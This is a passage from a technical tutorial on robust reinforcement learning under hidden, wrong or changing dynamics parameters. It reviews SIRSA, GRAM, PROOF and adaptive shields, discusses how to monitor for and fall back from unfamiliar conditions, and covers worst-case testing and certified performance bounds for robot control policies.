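- **The context changes during operation.** The arm's motors heat up, and its movements become weaker halfway through an episode.
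- **The environment differs in a way that no parameter describes.** The peg is bent, which neither a peg size nor a movement strength can represent.

System identification can correct a wrong uncertainty set or track a changing context if it can infer the parameter from the data in time. It cannot represent a bent peg, because every value it can output describes a straight peg.

### Wrong initial sets

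Xie and colleagues tested the half-cheetah with the true context outside the initial uncertainty set by 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the set's width, in every parameter at once. Returns fell faster for Multi-Set EPOpt, Multi-Set WCPG and a policy ensemble than for SIRSA and a version of SIRSA trained without CVaR. The policy ensemble draws five contexts from the initial set, gives each to a context-conditioned policy, and averages the results. These first three methods never update the set, whereas SIRSA's estimate can move outside the initial range.

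The published curves show average returns, so we can't tell from them how bad the worst cases became. System identification is also easier for the half-cheetah because its mass and friction, unlike the size of a peg, affect its motion at every step. SIRSA's predictors were trained only on contexts within the full training range, so there is little reason to trust their estimates far beyond it.

Set-membership estimation cannot produce estimates outside its initial range. If that range is 0.7 to 0.9 and a measurement is consistent only with values from 1.18 to 1.28, the estimated set is empty, which at least makes the failure easy to detect.

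If the range for one parameter is wrong, the ranges for the others are more likely to be wrong too. If the operator took both ranges from the same data sheet and the first movement contradicts one of them, the sheet may describe a different machine. A cautious designer would then replace the peg-size range with the full training range, even though nothing has contradicted that range yet.

### A context that changes during the episode

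In a second half-cheetah test, Xie and colleagues drew a new context from the initial set every 50 steps, so each 500-step episode had ten contexts. The table compares the results with average returns from their main test, where the context stayed fixed. The two tests used different uncertainty sets, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Method | Fixed context | New context every 50 steps |
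|---|---|---|
| SIRSA | 4872 ± 74 | 4913 ± 65 |
| Policy ensemble | 4714 ± 38 | 4698 ± 31 |
| Oracle | 4851 ± 38 | 4580 ± 63 |
| Multi-Set EPOpt | 4477 ± 231 | 4336 ± 247 |
| SIRSA without CVaR | 4393 ± 260 | 4277 ± 341 |
| Multi-Set WCPG | 4433 ± 253 | 3950 ± 486 |

SIRSA outscores the policy ensemble by 215 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. Xie and colleagues attribute this lead to SIRSA's adaptive risk sensitivity. That explanation is doubtful, because their half-cheetah result in the main test came from $\alpha = 1$, the plain average. If they used the same policies here, SIRSA's advantage must have another source.

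The test is also mild because every new context came from the initial set, so that set would always have contained the true context, even if the policy never updated it. A payload heavier than any in the set would be a harder test.

### Why an oracle can score lower

The oracle received the true context throughout and still scored 333 points less than SIRSA, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. Xie and colleagues trained the oracle only on episodes with a fixed context, so it was not necessarily optimal when the context changed. In principle, extra information cannot hurt the best policy for changing contexts, because that policy could ignore it. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) includes a theorem on this point for contexts that switch at random, which compares the best policy that observes the context with the best policy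 that has to estimate it.

The scores suggest that this mismatch is the main cause. With a fixed context, the oracle did as well as SIRSA, so it had learned to run. The comparison with the policy ensemble is stronger evidence, because the ensemble uses the same kind of context-conditioned policy as the oracle but gives it five guesses instead of the true context. The oracle scored 137 points higher than the ensemble with a fixed context and 118 points lower with a changing one, although the second gap is less than twice its standard error.

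A plausible explanation is that the oracle changes its gait abruptly at each switch, while the robot still has the posture and speed of the old gait. The ensemble's averaged gait works tolerably in several contexts and never changes. Mueller and colleagues' trading policies, which were also trained with a fixed hidden parameter, had a similar weakness. Training an oracle on episodes with switches would test this explanation, but Xie and colleagues did not report doing so.

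A policy can also learn poorly when it receives the true context as an input. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy for a simulated four-legged robot received the true mass of the torso. Its total reward over training was −20,673, compared with 57,552 for a policy with no context. On another task, driving a car up a steep slope, the policy with the true context did best by far. This learning problem probably contributed little to the half-cheetah result, because the oracle ran well in fixed contexts.

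Knowing the true context sometimes adds little because the state already reveals it. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, using a simulated point pulled toward one of four hidden corners. Knowing the corner would improve predictions of the next state by 1.006 nats if the current state held no evidence about it. In the states the point visited, the improvement was only 0.109 nats, because the point's position and velocity already showed which way it was being pulled. When they reset its position and velocity every ten steps, the improvement rose to 0.473 nats.

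The half-cheetah's state consists of velocities, so it may carry similar evidence. This would explain why an oracle gains little, but not why it does worse. Just after a switch, the velocities still reflect the old context, which could mislead any policy that relies on them.

### Keeping the set up to date

An identification model that assumes a fixed context becomes overconfident when the context drifts. The simplest correction is to widen each side of the estimated range at every step by the most the parameter could change in that step. Suppose the arm's movement strength is 1.20 ± 0.025 and can drift by 0.002 per step. After 20 steps without new evidence, the range should be 1.20 ± 0.065. If evidence arrives steadily, it offsets this widening, and the range settles at a width that depends on how fast the parameter drifts.

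Sudden changes need different treatment because they leave the history with data from two contexts. If the predictors use the last 16 steps, their input stays mixed for 16 steps after each change, which is about a third of the time when changes come every 50 steps. A designer can have the system clear the history and return to the initial uncertainty set when it detects a change. If changes come faster than the model can identify them, the policy should keep a set that covers the full range over which the parameter moves.

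### Teacher-student adaptation

Many walking robots use a form of identification that never outputs physical parameters. Training has two stages:

1. A *teacher* receives the true context from the simulator. One network compresses the context into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and the policy receives this code along with the state. Reinforcement learning trains both networks, so the code comes to represent whatever about the context helps the policy.
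2. A *student* has no access to the context. A second network, the adaptation module, estimates the code from recent states and actions, and training minimises the squared difference between its estimate and the teacher's code.

On the real robot, the policy acts on the student's estimate of the code. Two robots with different masses can have the same code if they require the same gait, so the student doesn't have to tell them apart. But the code has no physical units, so an operator cannot enter a known range of payloads.

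The student's estimates are never perfect. *Beyond Robustness* (2025), which trains a four-legged robot to carry unknown loads, reports that the student's actions deviate from the teacher's, which lowers performance. It therefore trains the student further with reinforcement learning in the same simulator. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues instead replace the separate stages with a single training phase.

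Neither change lets the policy detect when its estimate is meaningless. If a robot trained only on hard floors steps onto foam, the adaptation module still outputs a code, and the policy still acts on it.

### How GRAM detects unfamiliar dynamics

Queeney and colleagues designed GRAM for this problem. It gives the adaptation module a measure of uncertainty and a special code for situations the module doesn't recognise.

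The adaptation module receives the last 16 steps of history, about a third of a second, along with a random input. It is trained to match the teacher's code whatever the random input is. The random input therefore has little effect on the output for familiar histories, but training has not removed its effect for unfamiliar ones, so the outputs vary. At each step, GRAM runs the module with eight random inputs and averages the eight estimates to get $\hat\mu$. It also computes the variance of each entry of the code across the estimates and sums these variances to get $v$.

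The policy then receives the blend

$$z = w\,\hat\mu + (1 - w)\,z_{\text{rob}}, \qquad w = e^{-\beta \max(v - \delta,\, 0)},$$

where $z_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust code, a list of zeros. Queeney and colleagues set $\delta$ and $\beta$ from the values of $v$ on familiar test runs. They set $\delta$ to the 90% quantile $q_{90}$, so the policy uses the adaptive estimate alone unless $v$ is higher than in nine-tenths of familiar steps. They chose $\beta$ to make $w = 0.01$ at the 99% quantile $q_{99}$, which means $\beta = \ln(100)/(q_{99} - q_{90})$.

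Suppose $q_{90} = 0.2$ and $q_{99} = 0.6$. Then $\beta = 4.61/0.4 \approx 11.5$. Halfway between the quantiles, at $v = 0.4$, the weight is

$$w = e^{-11.5 \times 0.2} = 100^{-1/2} = 0.10.$$

The policy is then already 90% of the way to the robust code. The weight is 0.32 a quarter of the way between the quantiles, so the blend is fairly close to a switch. By design, it responds to about 10% of steps even in familiar conditions.

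The robust code is useful only because the policy learns how to respond to it during training. Some simulated robots receive the teacher's code and walk normally. Others receive the robust code while an adversary, a second policy trained to minimise their return, pushes them forwards or sideways 5% of the time. The pushes grow over training until they change the robot's speed by up to 1 metre per second. Robots alternate between the two groups, so a single episode can include both conditions.

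GRAM's uncertainty measure does not solve the peg problem, for the same reason that the spread of SIRSA's predictors does not. Histories before contact look familiar whatever the peg's size, so $v$ stays low even though those histories contain no information about the size. A designer who faces both problems could give one policy an uncertainty set for the listed parameters and a robust code for everything else, but this combination is untested.

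### What GRAM's tests found

Queeney and colleagues trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in simulation on flat, solid ground. Training varied the payload from −1 to 3 kg, as well as friction, motor strength and joint calibration. They then tested the robot in moderately unfamiliar conditions (a 6 kg payload, a 5° slope, 5 cm bumps or a frozen back hip joint) and very unfamiliar ones (a 9 kg payload, a 10° slope, 10 cm bumps or a random frozen joint). The test payloads exceed the training range, while none of the listed parameters describes the slopes or bumps.

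The scores measure how well the robot followed speed commands, with a maximum of 1. Robust training uses only the adversary, and contextual training is the standard teacher-student method.

| Method | Familiar | Moderately unfamiliar | Very unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Robust training | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Contextual training | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
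| GRAM without the blend | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| GRAM with separate episodes for each kind of training | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Two separate policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Unlike the three standard methods, GRAM came close to the best method in every column. But the blend contributed little to this, since the same policy without it scored 0.55 in very unfamiliar conditions and slightly higher than full GRAM in the others. Most of the gain came from mixing normal and adversarial experience within episodes, since keeping them in separate episodes lowered the score to 0.46. A designer with limited time should therefore start with the training mixture and add the uncertainty measure later.

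Another simulated test compared two training ranges on a 9 kg payload. With the usual range of up to 3 kg, robust training beat contextual training, and GRAM performed about as well as robust training. With a range of up to 9 kg, contextual training did best because it could identify the payload, while robust training was too conservative. GRAM then performed about as well as contextual training, with no change to its design, because its uncertainty stayed low for payloads it had trained on. The test shows that training on a wider range works better than relying on a fallback when a designer can name the parameter and simulate that range.

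Queeney and colleagues also ran 105 trials in which the real robot had to walk 6 metres, with five trials for each of three methods in each of seven scenarios. All three methods succeeded in every trial of the four easier scenarios, with average times of 8.17 seconds for GRAM, 8.71 for robust training and 9.38 for contextual training. Contextual training had the best score in familiar simulated conditions but was the slowest even on the unmodified robot, so the real robot was apparently already somewhat unfamiliar to it.

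The three harder scenarios separated the methods more clearly:

| Scenario | GRAM | Robust training | Contextual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The difference between 15 and 12 successes could easily be due to chance, since a difference at least this large would occur about 22% of the time if the two methods were equally reliable. A difference as large as that between 12 and 2 would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The trials are therefore strong evidence that adversarial training helps on hard terrain, but only weak evidence that GRAM is more reliable than robust training alone.

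Many of contextual training's failures came when conditions changed within a trial, such as when the robot first stepped onto the foam. The robustly trained robot instead failed by getting stuck, because it had learned a wide, cautious gait. Queeney and colleagues point out that GRAM's fallback can only be as good as its adversary. Training against pushes evidently helped with payloads and foam, but may not help with every unexpected condition.

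### Switching instead of blending

Training only with full codes and the robust code leaves a policy untrained on the values in between. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids these values with a hard switch. Its robot, also a Go2, uses a depth camera to see the terrain and falls back on its sense of its own body when the image becomes unreliable. In training, the teacher's terrain code is either fully present or replaced with zeros.

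A trained gate scores each image from 0 to 1. The gate closes when the score falls below 0.5 and reopens only when it reaches 0.8. This gap, called hysteresis, prevents the policy from switching back and forth between two modes, as it could if the score fluctuated around a single threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested the robot in simulation with badly corrupted images on five types of ordinary terrain. The full method had success rates of 95% to 100%. Removing the uncertainty estimate and the gate reduced them to 73% to 96%, and removing the teacher's fallback training reduced them to zero on every terrain. As with GRAM, training the fallback mattered more than the mechanism that triggers it.

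The uncertainty signal also gave false alarms. It rose sharply whenever the robot jumped across a gap, because the edge of the gap had left the camera's view, although the camera was working properly. Wang and colleagues describe the signal as a relative measure, not a calibrated probability of error. Designers should test such a signal during normal but demanding movements, when an unnecessary fallback could itself cause a fall.

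### Blocking risky actions while the estimate catches up

A shield is a separate check that can replace the policy's action before the machine carries it out. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) bases its shield on a model that infers the current dynamics from recent transitions. For each candidate action, the model predicts the next state and its distance from danger. The shield subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors and blocks the action if no distance remains. When the dynamics change, the errors grow and the margin widens.

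Simulated robots were trained with gravity, mass, friction and two other hidden parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested with values between 0.15 and 0.3 and between 1.7 and 2.5. With the shield and a training objective that discourages risky actions, the robots earned high returns with few violations. But the shield usually checks only one or two steps ahead. In the peg task, no single step towards the near box appears dangerous, so such a shield would let the arm commit to the wrong box.

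In July 2026, Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a shield that responds to predicted changes. The idea is that a change is dangerous if it comes faster than the learning system can recover from it. The method compares two quantities:

- *Demand* is the size of the coming change. One network summarises recent transitions as a latent context, and another forecasts this context ten updates ahead. Demand $A$ is the distance between the current context and the forecast.
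- *Capacity* is the size of change the system has handled before. It is a high quantile $C$ of the changes in training after which the rate of safety violations fell below a chosen level within 1000 steps.

If the ratio $\rho = A/C$ is at most 1, the shield uses its normal limit $\tau_0$ on the predicted risk of an action. Above 1, the limit tightens to

$$\tau = \tau_0 - \lambda(\rho - 1),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the shield reacts. With a normal limit of 0.30, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1.5$, the limit falls to 0.25. The shield would then block an action with a predicted risk of 0.27 that it would normally allow, and choose the permitted action with the lowest risk. If no action meets the limit, it uses a conservative fallback. The full method also lowers the reward for risky actions during training whenever $\rho$ exceeds 1.

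Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness changed at random. The table gives the share of steps with a safety violation, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | First 1000 steps after a change | Worst 1000-step period | Steps 3000 to 5000 after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Adjusted reward only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
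| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Both versions with a shield had fewer violations than the unprotected car, but the test is a poor measure of adaptation speed. The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so a 1000-step window contained about 500 changes. The windows soon after a change and long after it therefore measured almost the same thing, which is why the unprotected car scored about 7% in both. Such traffic is also nearly impossible to forecast ten steps ahead, so a good forecast would always be close to the average pattern.

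The comparison does not include a shield with a fixed limit, so the improvement could come from shielding in general rather than from the forecast. Tomashevskiy also does not fully analyze how well the car performed its task, so the shield may have improved safety by making the car merge more slowly. The proposal is more promising for gradual, predictable changes, such as a motor heating up over several minutes.

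When a policy's networks stay fixed in use, as SIRSA's do, its ability to handle changing conditions depends on how quickly it identifies each change. If the arm needs five steps to re-estimate the strength of its movements, the estimate is out of date about a tenth of the time when the strength changes every 50 steps, and almost always when it changes every five.

### What to monitor and when to fall back

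The most widely useful signal is the error of a one-step prediction. SIRSA has no model for this, but a designer can train one in the same simulator to predict the next state from the state, the action and the estimated context. The way the error behaves then helps to tell the three failures apart:

| Failure | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong initial set | The estimate settles outside the initial range, and the error becomes normal | Accept the new estimate, and use the full training range for parameters the data haven't revealed |
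| Changed context | The error jumps, then falls as the estimate moves | Clear the history, return to the initial set and identify again |
| Difference that no parameter describes | The error stays high whatever the estimate | Switch to a practised robust mode or a conventional controller, or stop |

The alarm threshold should be set using whole episodes. If the error exceeds the threshold on 0.1% of normal steps, and errors at different steps are independent, about 5% of 50-step episodes and 39% of 500-step episodes will contain a false alarm. A simpler method is to record the largest error in each of 1000 normal episodes and choose a threshold that only ten of these errors exceed, which gives a false alarm in about 1% of episodes.

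The rate of interventions over longer periods can help detect unfamiliar conditions. GRAM's weight falls below 1 on about 10% of familiar steps, so if it does so on 40% of a robot's steps, the robot is probably in unfamiliar conditions, even if it hasn't fallen. Kwon and colleagues' full safety check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and task. They recommend reporting such rates to help detect when a system is operating outside its guarantees, and warn that a shield can create false confidence if its training data lack extreme conditions.

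No monitor can detect an oversized peg before contact, so the initial uncertainty set has to be wide enough to protect against it.

In other problems, the alarm has to come before the agent commits to a course of action. If the far box is 30 steps away in a 50-step episode, the arm has to turn towards it by step 20, or sooner if it has already moved the other way. The designer should compute this deadline in simulation and have the agent default to the cautious action if an alarm is still active at the deadline.

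The fallback needs testing under the conditions that trigger it. An arm can usually stop and hold its position, but a robot in mid-stride cannot. A conventional controller may also depend on the same faulty sensor or incorrect payload value as the learned policy. Returning to normal operation should require stronger evidence than leaving it, as with Wang and colleagues' gate. If the cause is still unknown when the episode ends, the operator should keep the machine in its fallback mode until someone has inspected it.

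## Testing the worst case and the cost of caution

A cautious policy may still do badly in the hardest contexts, or it may do well there only by giving up too much return in the others. A test therefore has to report both worst-case and average returns, and compare them with those of other policies on the same uncertainty sets.

### Designing the comparison

The test sets should be centred on contexts that never appeared in training. The designer draws many contexts from each set, runs the policy in each one, and records the lowest and the average return. The designer also needs to repeat training with several random seeds, because two runs of the same algorithm can produce policies of very different quality.

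Four comparison policies help to explain the scores:

- An identification-only policy uses the same predictors as SIRSA but trains on the plain average. If SIRSA does better, training on the worst contexts probably helped.
- A multi-set robust policy receives the initial set but never narrows it. If SIRSA does better, identification probably helped.
- A single-set robust policy has no set input, so its gap to the multi-set policy shows how much knowing the set is worth.
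- An oracle shows how much return the missing information costs.

Xie and colleagues included all four. They used 20 new sets, drew 50 contexts uniformly from each, and ran one episode per context. They repeated this for ten trained policies per method.

### The main results of 2022

Each cell gives the worst-case return with its standard error over the ten policies, then the average return in brackets.

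| Method | Point mass | Minitaur | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRSA | 37.9 ± 0.2 (41.7) | 187.8 ± 7.6 (214.3) | 4146 ± 112 (4872) | 83.4 ± 4.5 (109.5) |
| Identification only | 37.6 ± 0.3 (41.5) | 174.0 ± 10.8 (211.8) | 3774 ± 318 (4393) | 73.7 ± 4.3 (101.3) |
| Policy ensemble | 36.8 ± 0.3 (41.7) | 178.0 ± 7.1 (212.5) | 3988 ± 75 (4714) | 45.2 ± 3.0 (92.9) |
| Multi-Set EPOpt | 37.1 ± 0.5 (40.7) | 183.1 ± 7.5 (216.7) | 3806 ± 224 (4477) | 70.6 ± 3.6 (96.9) |
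| Multi-Set WCPG | 34.7 ± 0.7 (39.0) | 174.5 ± 10.0 (206.9) | 3871 ± 207 (4433) | 68.3 ± 4.6 (92.0) |
| EPOpt | 36.3 ± 0.6 (40.5) | 172.2 ± 7.3 (199.9) | 2272 ± 218 (2717) | 43.2 ± 5.4 (75.1) |
| WCPG | 34.8 ± 0.6 (39.3) | 165.5 ± 17.7 (193.7) | 3747 ± 229 (4305) | 33.8 ± 7.2 (63.2) |
| Oracle | 38.6 ± 0.3 (42.6) | 172.2 ± 4.1 (208.0) | 4246 ± 59 (4851) | 78.2 ± 3.6 (122.0) |

(The peg scores exceed what the published reward allows, so only their relative sizes mean anything.)

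SIRSA had the highest worst-case return on every task among the methods without access to the true context. Its leads over the runner-up were small, at 0.3 on the point mass, 4.7 on the Minitaur, 158 on the half-cheetah and 9.7 on peg insertion. These are between 0.4 and 1.6 standard errors of the difference, so chance could easily produce any one of them. Coming first on all four tasks is better evidence, because equally good methods would probably each come first on some tasks. SIRSA's leads over single-set EPOpt on the half-cheetah and peg tasks are more than five standard errors and clearly real.

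Xie and colleagues highlighted a result if it was more than one standard error above the others. This rule is lenient because two equally good methods with the same standard error will differ by more than one standard error about 48% of the time.

The oracle trained on average return, and its worst-case score was below SIRSA's on the Minitaur and on peg insertion, so it is not an upper limit here. It did have the highest average on peg insertion, 12.5 points above SIRSA, so knowing the peg's size and the strength of the arm's movements clearly helps.

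Each entry in the worst-case column also appears to be an average of 20 minima, one per set, so it can obscure a failure in a single set. An average of 83.4, for example, could come from nineteen sets with a minimum of 87.8 and one with a minimum of 0. A safety test should list the minimum for each set.

### The maximum uncertainty set

Another half-cheetah test used the full training range as the initial set. The last column is the standard error multiplied by $\sqrt{10}$, which estimates how much individual training runs differed.

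| Method | Return on the full range | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SIRSA | 4281 ± 73 | 231 |
| Oracle | 4203 ± 91 | 288 |
| Policy ensemble | 3619 ± 95 | 300 |
| Identification only | 3608 ± 468 | 1480 |
| WCPG | 3598 ± 339 | 1072 |
| Multi-Set EPOpt | 3360 ± 498 | 1575 |
| Multi-Set WCPG | 3055 ± 456 | 1442 |
| EPOpt | 1516 ± 253 | 800 |

These returns are probably worst-case, though Xie and colleagues do not state whether they are worst-case or average. The oracle does not use the uncertainty set, so its average should change little between the two tests. But its score of 4203 is far below its earlier average of 4851 and close to its earlier worst case of 4246.

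SIRSA's lead over the policy ensemble is 5.5 standard errors, much clearer than in the main test. Its lead of 921 over Multi-Set EPOpt is only 1.8 standard errors, because the Multi-Set EPOpt runs varied so much. An operator deploys one trained policy rather than the average of ten, so a method whose runs differ by 1500 points is risky even if its average is good.

Single-set EPOpt came last even though it was trained on exactly this range. When the set is always the same, the set input carries no information, so Multi-Set EPOpt's advantage must come from differences in training. The order reverses for WCPG, where the single-set version is ahead by about one standard error. Single-set EPOpt's score of 1516 is therefore good evidence that it trained badly, but weak evidence against single-set robust learning in general. The test does support Xie and colleagues' more modest conclusion that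 training on many sets doesn't prevent a policy from handling the largest one.

### How much of the gain comes from caution

The next table gives SIRSA's worst-case return, with the average in brackets, at each value of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Point mass | Minitaur | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37.9 (41.8) | 169.1 (205.4) | 3742 (4288) | 81.1 (106.0) |
| 0.5 | 37.9 (41.7) | 167.1 (199.6) | 4126 (4806) | 83.4 (109.5) |
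| 0.75 | 37.5 (41.9) | 149.6 (192.7) | 3583 (4103) | 76.2 (102.1) |
| 1 | 37.4 (41.3) | 187.8 (214.3) | 4146 (4872) | 73.5 (103.1) |

SIRSA's main scores on the Minitaur and half-cheetah come from training with $\alpha = 1$, which optimizes the plain average, so caution cannot explain its lead on those tasks. EPOpt and Multi-Set EPOpt also had their best worst-case scores at $\alpha = 1$ on every task except peg insertion. Most of the main table therefore compares policies trained on average performance, even though the methods are designed for robustness.

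At $\alpha = 1$, SIRSA is also nearly the same algorithm as the identification-only policy, with the same networks and settings. The main difference is that SIRSA averages the critic's predictions over 50 contexts from the current set. This may make training steadier, but the gaps of 13.8 on the Minitaur and 372 on the half-cheetah are each only about one standard error.

The half-cheetah scores also rise, fall and rise again as $\alpha$ increases. Caution does not explain this pattern, which gives an idea of how much training runs vary for other reasons.

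Caution probably explains the result on the peg task, where both low settings beat both high ones. The identification-only policy scored 73.7, almost the same as SIRSA at $\alpha = 1$. Caution should help here because the peg's size is the only parameter in these tasks that is impossible to identify in time and harmful to get wrong. But the difference between 83.4 and 73.5 is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the experiment would be worth repeating with more seeds.

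The average was also higher at $\alpha = 0.5$ (109.5) than at $\alpha = 1$ (103.1). Training at $\alpha = 1$ aims to maximise the average, and a policy that achieved this could not have a lower average than a cautious one. Either the training fell short of that objective or the difference is partly due to chance.

Xie and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the same scores they reported, so those scores are probably somewhat too high. If four settings are equally good, the best of four independent measurements is on average about one standard error above the true value. On the half-cheetah, SIRSA's standard errors ranged from 72 to 298, so selection could account for much of its lead of 158 over the policy ensemble, which has no $\alpha$ to choose.

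### What a sample minimum can miss

The lowest return among 50 sampled contexts is only an upper bound on the worst-case return over the uncertainty set. If a policy fails in a share $p$ of the set, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss the failures is $(1-p)^n$.

| Share of the set where the policy fails | Chance that 50 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
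| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 1 in 256 | 82% | 766 |

In the last row, the half-cheetah fails only when all eight of its parameters are in the unfavourable half of their ranges. The 2022 test would miss such a region in most of its sets.

Drawing more contexts can only lower the minimum return, so a method tested on 500 contexts tends to look worse than the same method tested on 50. On average, about 2% of the contexts in a set have returns below the minimum of 50 draws. Averaging the lowest five of 50 returns gives a steadier number, which estimates CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$.

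Running one episode per context adds an error in the other direction, since the lowest-scoring of 50 episodes may come from an ordinary context with bad luck. This matters most for the Minitaur and half-cheetah, whose commands fail at random. Rerunning the ten lowest-scoring contexts many times, with new random numbers, would show which ones are hard.

Random draws are also inefficient when the designer knows where a failure is likely. In the peg task, the designer should test sizes just above and just below the limit of the near hole, at both extremes of movement strength. When the likely location is unknown, an algorithm can search for failures. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) trains a second learner to find scenarios in which a controller falls far short of a reference policy. A large shortfall proves that the controller could have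 done much better, but a small one proves little unless both the search and the reference policy are close to optimal.

### Certified bounds for new environments

A sample minimum becomes more useful with a statement of how often a new context could fall below it. Suppose the designer knows the policy's exact expected return in $N$ contexts, drawn independently from the distribution it will meet in use. With confidence $1-\eta$, the share of contexts with a return below the lowest of these is at most

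$$\varepsilon = 1 - \eta^{1/N}.$$

With 50 contexts and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 5.8%, so the "worst case" covers roughly 94% of the set.

In practice the designer has to estimate the return in each context from a limited number of runs. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, derived a bound that includes this second source of error. The method has four steps:

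1. Draw environments from the unknown distribution and divide them into a training group and a verification group.
2. Train a policy on the training group by any method.
3. In each verification environment, record many runs and use them to calculate a lower bound on the policy's performance. Each bound may be wrong with probability at most $\gamma$.
4. Take the lowest of these bounds as the guarantee, and calculate the risk $\varepsilon$ that a new environment falls below it.

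With many environments, a few of the bounds in step 3 may be wrong, so the calculation relies on only $K$ of the $N$ being right. The risk is the solution of

$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(N, 1-\gamma) \ge K\right] - (1-\eta) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-K}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(N, 1-\gamma)$ is the number of correct bounds.

One of their examples is a drone that flies past obstacles in unknown wind. The example uses $N = 300$, $\gamma = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.01$. All 300 bounds are right with probability 97.0%, below the required 99%, but at least 299 are right with probability 99.96%. Subtracting the required 99% leaves 0.96% for the right-hand side, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives about 2.2%. If the bounds had been exact, the simpler formula would have given 1.5%.

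Schnitzer and colleagues report a slightly more cautious 2.7%. They certify, with 99% confidence, that the drone reaches its target safely with probability at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of environments. In tests on 1000 new environments, that probability fell below 0.71 in only 0.3%.

The designer can also discard the lowest few bounds, which raises both the guaranteed performance and the risk. Discarding five of the 300 raised the risk bound to 5.2%, and discarding ten raised it to 7.5%. The observed shares were 2.3% and 5.7%. The designer should fix the number to discard before seeing the results.

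### Newer bounds for continuous control

The 2024 experiments used a finite-state model of each environment, and the bounds loosen as the model grows. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate each lower bound directly from the returns of the runs. The designer chooses a required performance level and counts the environments whose lower bound is below it. This count gives a bound on how often a new environment would fall short. Their tests included simulated cheetahs and walkers with varying mass and size. The certificates held in every test and were tighter than those of the 2024 method on the same data, especially in a larger grid world.

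In the peg task, suppose the designer requires a 90% success rate and runs the policy 100 times in each of 300 contexts. If all 100 attempts in a context succeed, the lower bound on the success rate there is $0.0001^{1/100} \approx 0.912$, which meets the requirement. A single jam reduces the bound to about 0.889, and the context counts as falling short. If none of the 300 contexts falls short, the 2026 equation gives $\varepsilon \approx 5.0\%$ with 99% confidence. This takes 30,000 episodes, which is practical in simulation.

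The cheetah and walker policies received the true parameters, so those tests did not involve hidden contexts. The theorem applies to any fixed policy, including a set-conditioned one, but it has not been tested on that kind of policy. For SIRSA, each draw would have to pair an initial set with a context, with each pair drawn as often as it is expected to occur in operation.

These bounds concern the policy's average performance in a new environment. If each peg gets only one attempt, the probability of failure in the next episode is the better measure. Estimating it with standard bounds requires one episode per context, because repeated episodes in the same context are not independent evidence about new contexts.

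Several limits remain:

- The guarantee covers most environments and not all of them, which *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes can be undesirable in safety-critical use.
- The test contexts must come from the same distribution as the real ones. If no context is more than three times as common in operation as in the test, a 1% risk can become at most 3%. Without such a limit, the certificate says nothing about operation.
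- The certificate applies to a finished policy. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) train a policy further on states that a first check finds tentatively unsafe. After such a step, the final test needs new data.

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) instead calculates a bound on expected return during training. The bound can therefore show that an average is unreliable, but it does not protect against a bad context.

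### Evidence from the real machine

These simulated results do not account for errors in the simulator, so the designer also needs real trials. Real trials are expensive, and an operator will want to stop as soon as the result is clear. But ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. Checking after every trial makes a good result more likely to appear by chance.

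Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use a method that allows checking at any time. For each possible success rate $\mu$, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against $\mu$ before each trial. After an outcome $y$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the gambler's wealth changes from $M$ to

$$M\left[1 + \lambda(y - \mu)\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the stake. If $\mu$ is the true rate, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every $\mu$ for which it does.

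For $\mu = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, a success multiplies the wealth by 1.5. Eight successes in a row raise it to 25.6, which rules out a success rate of 50% or less. A test with the number of trials fixed in advance would need only five successes, because it doesn't allow early stopping.

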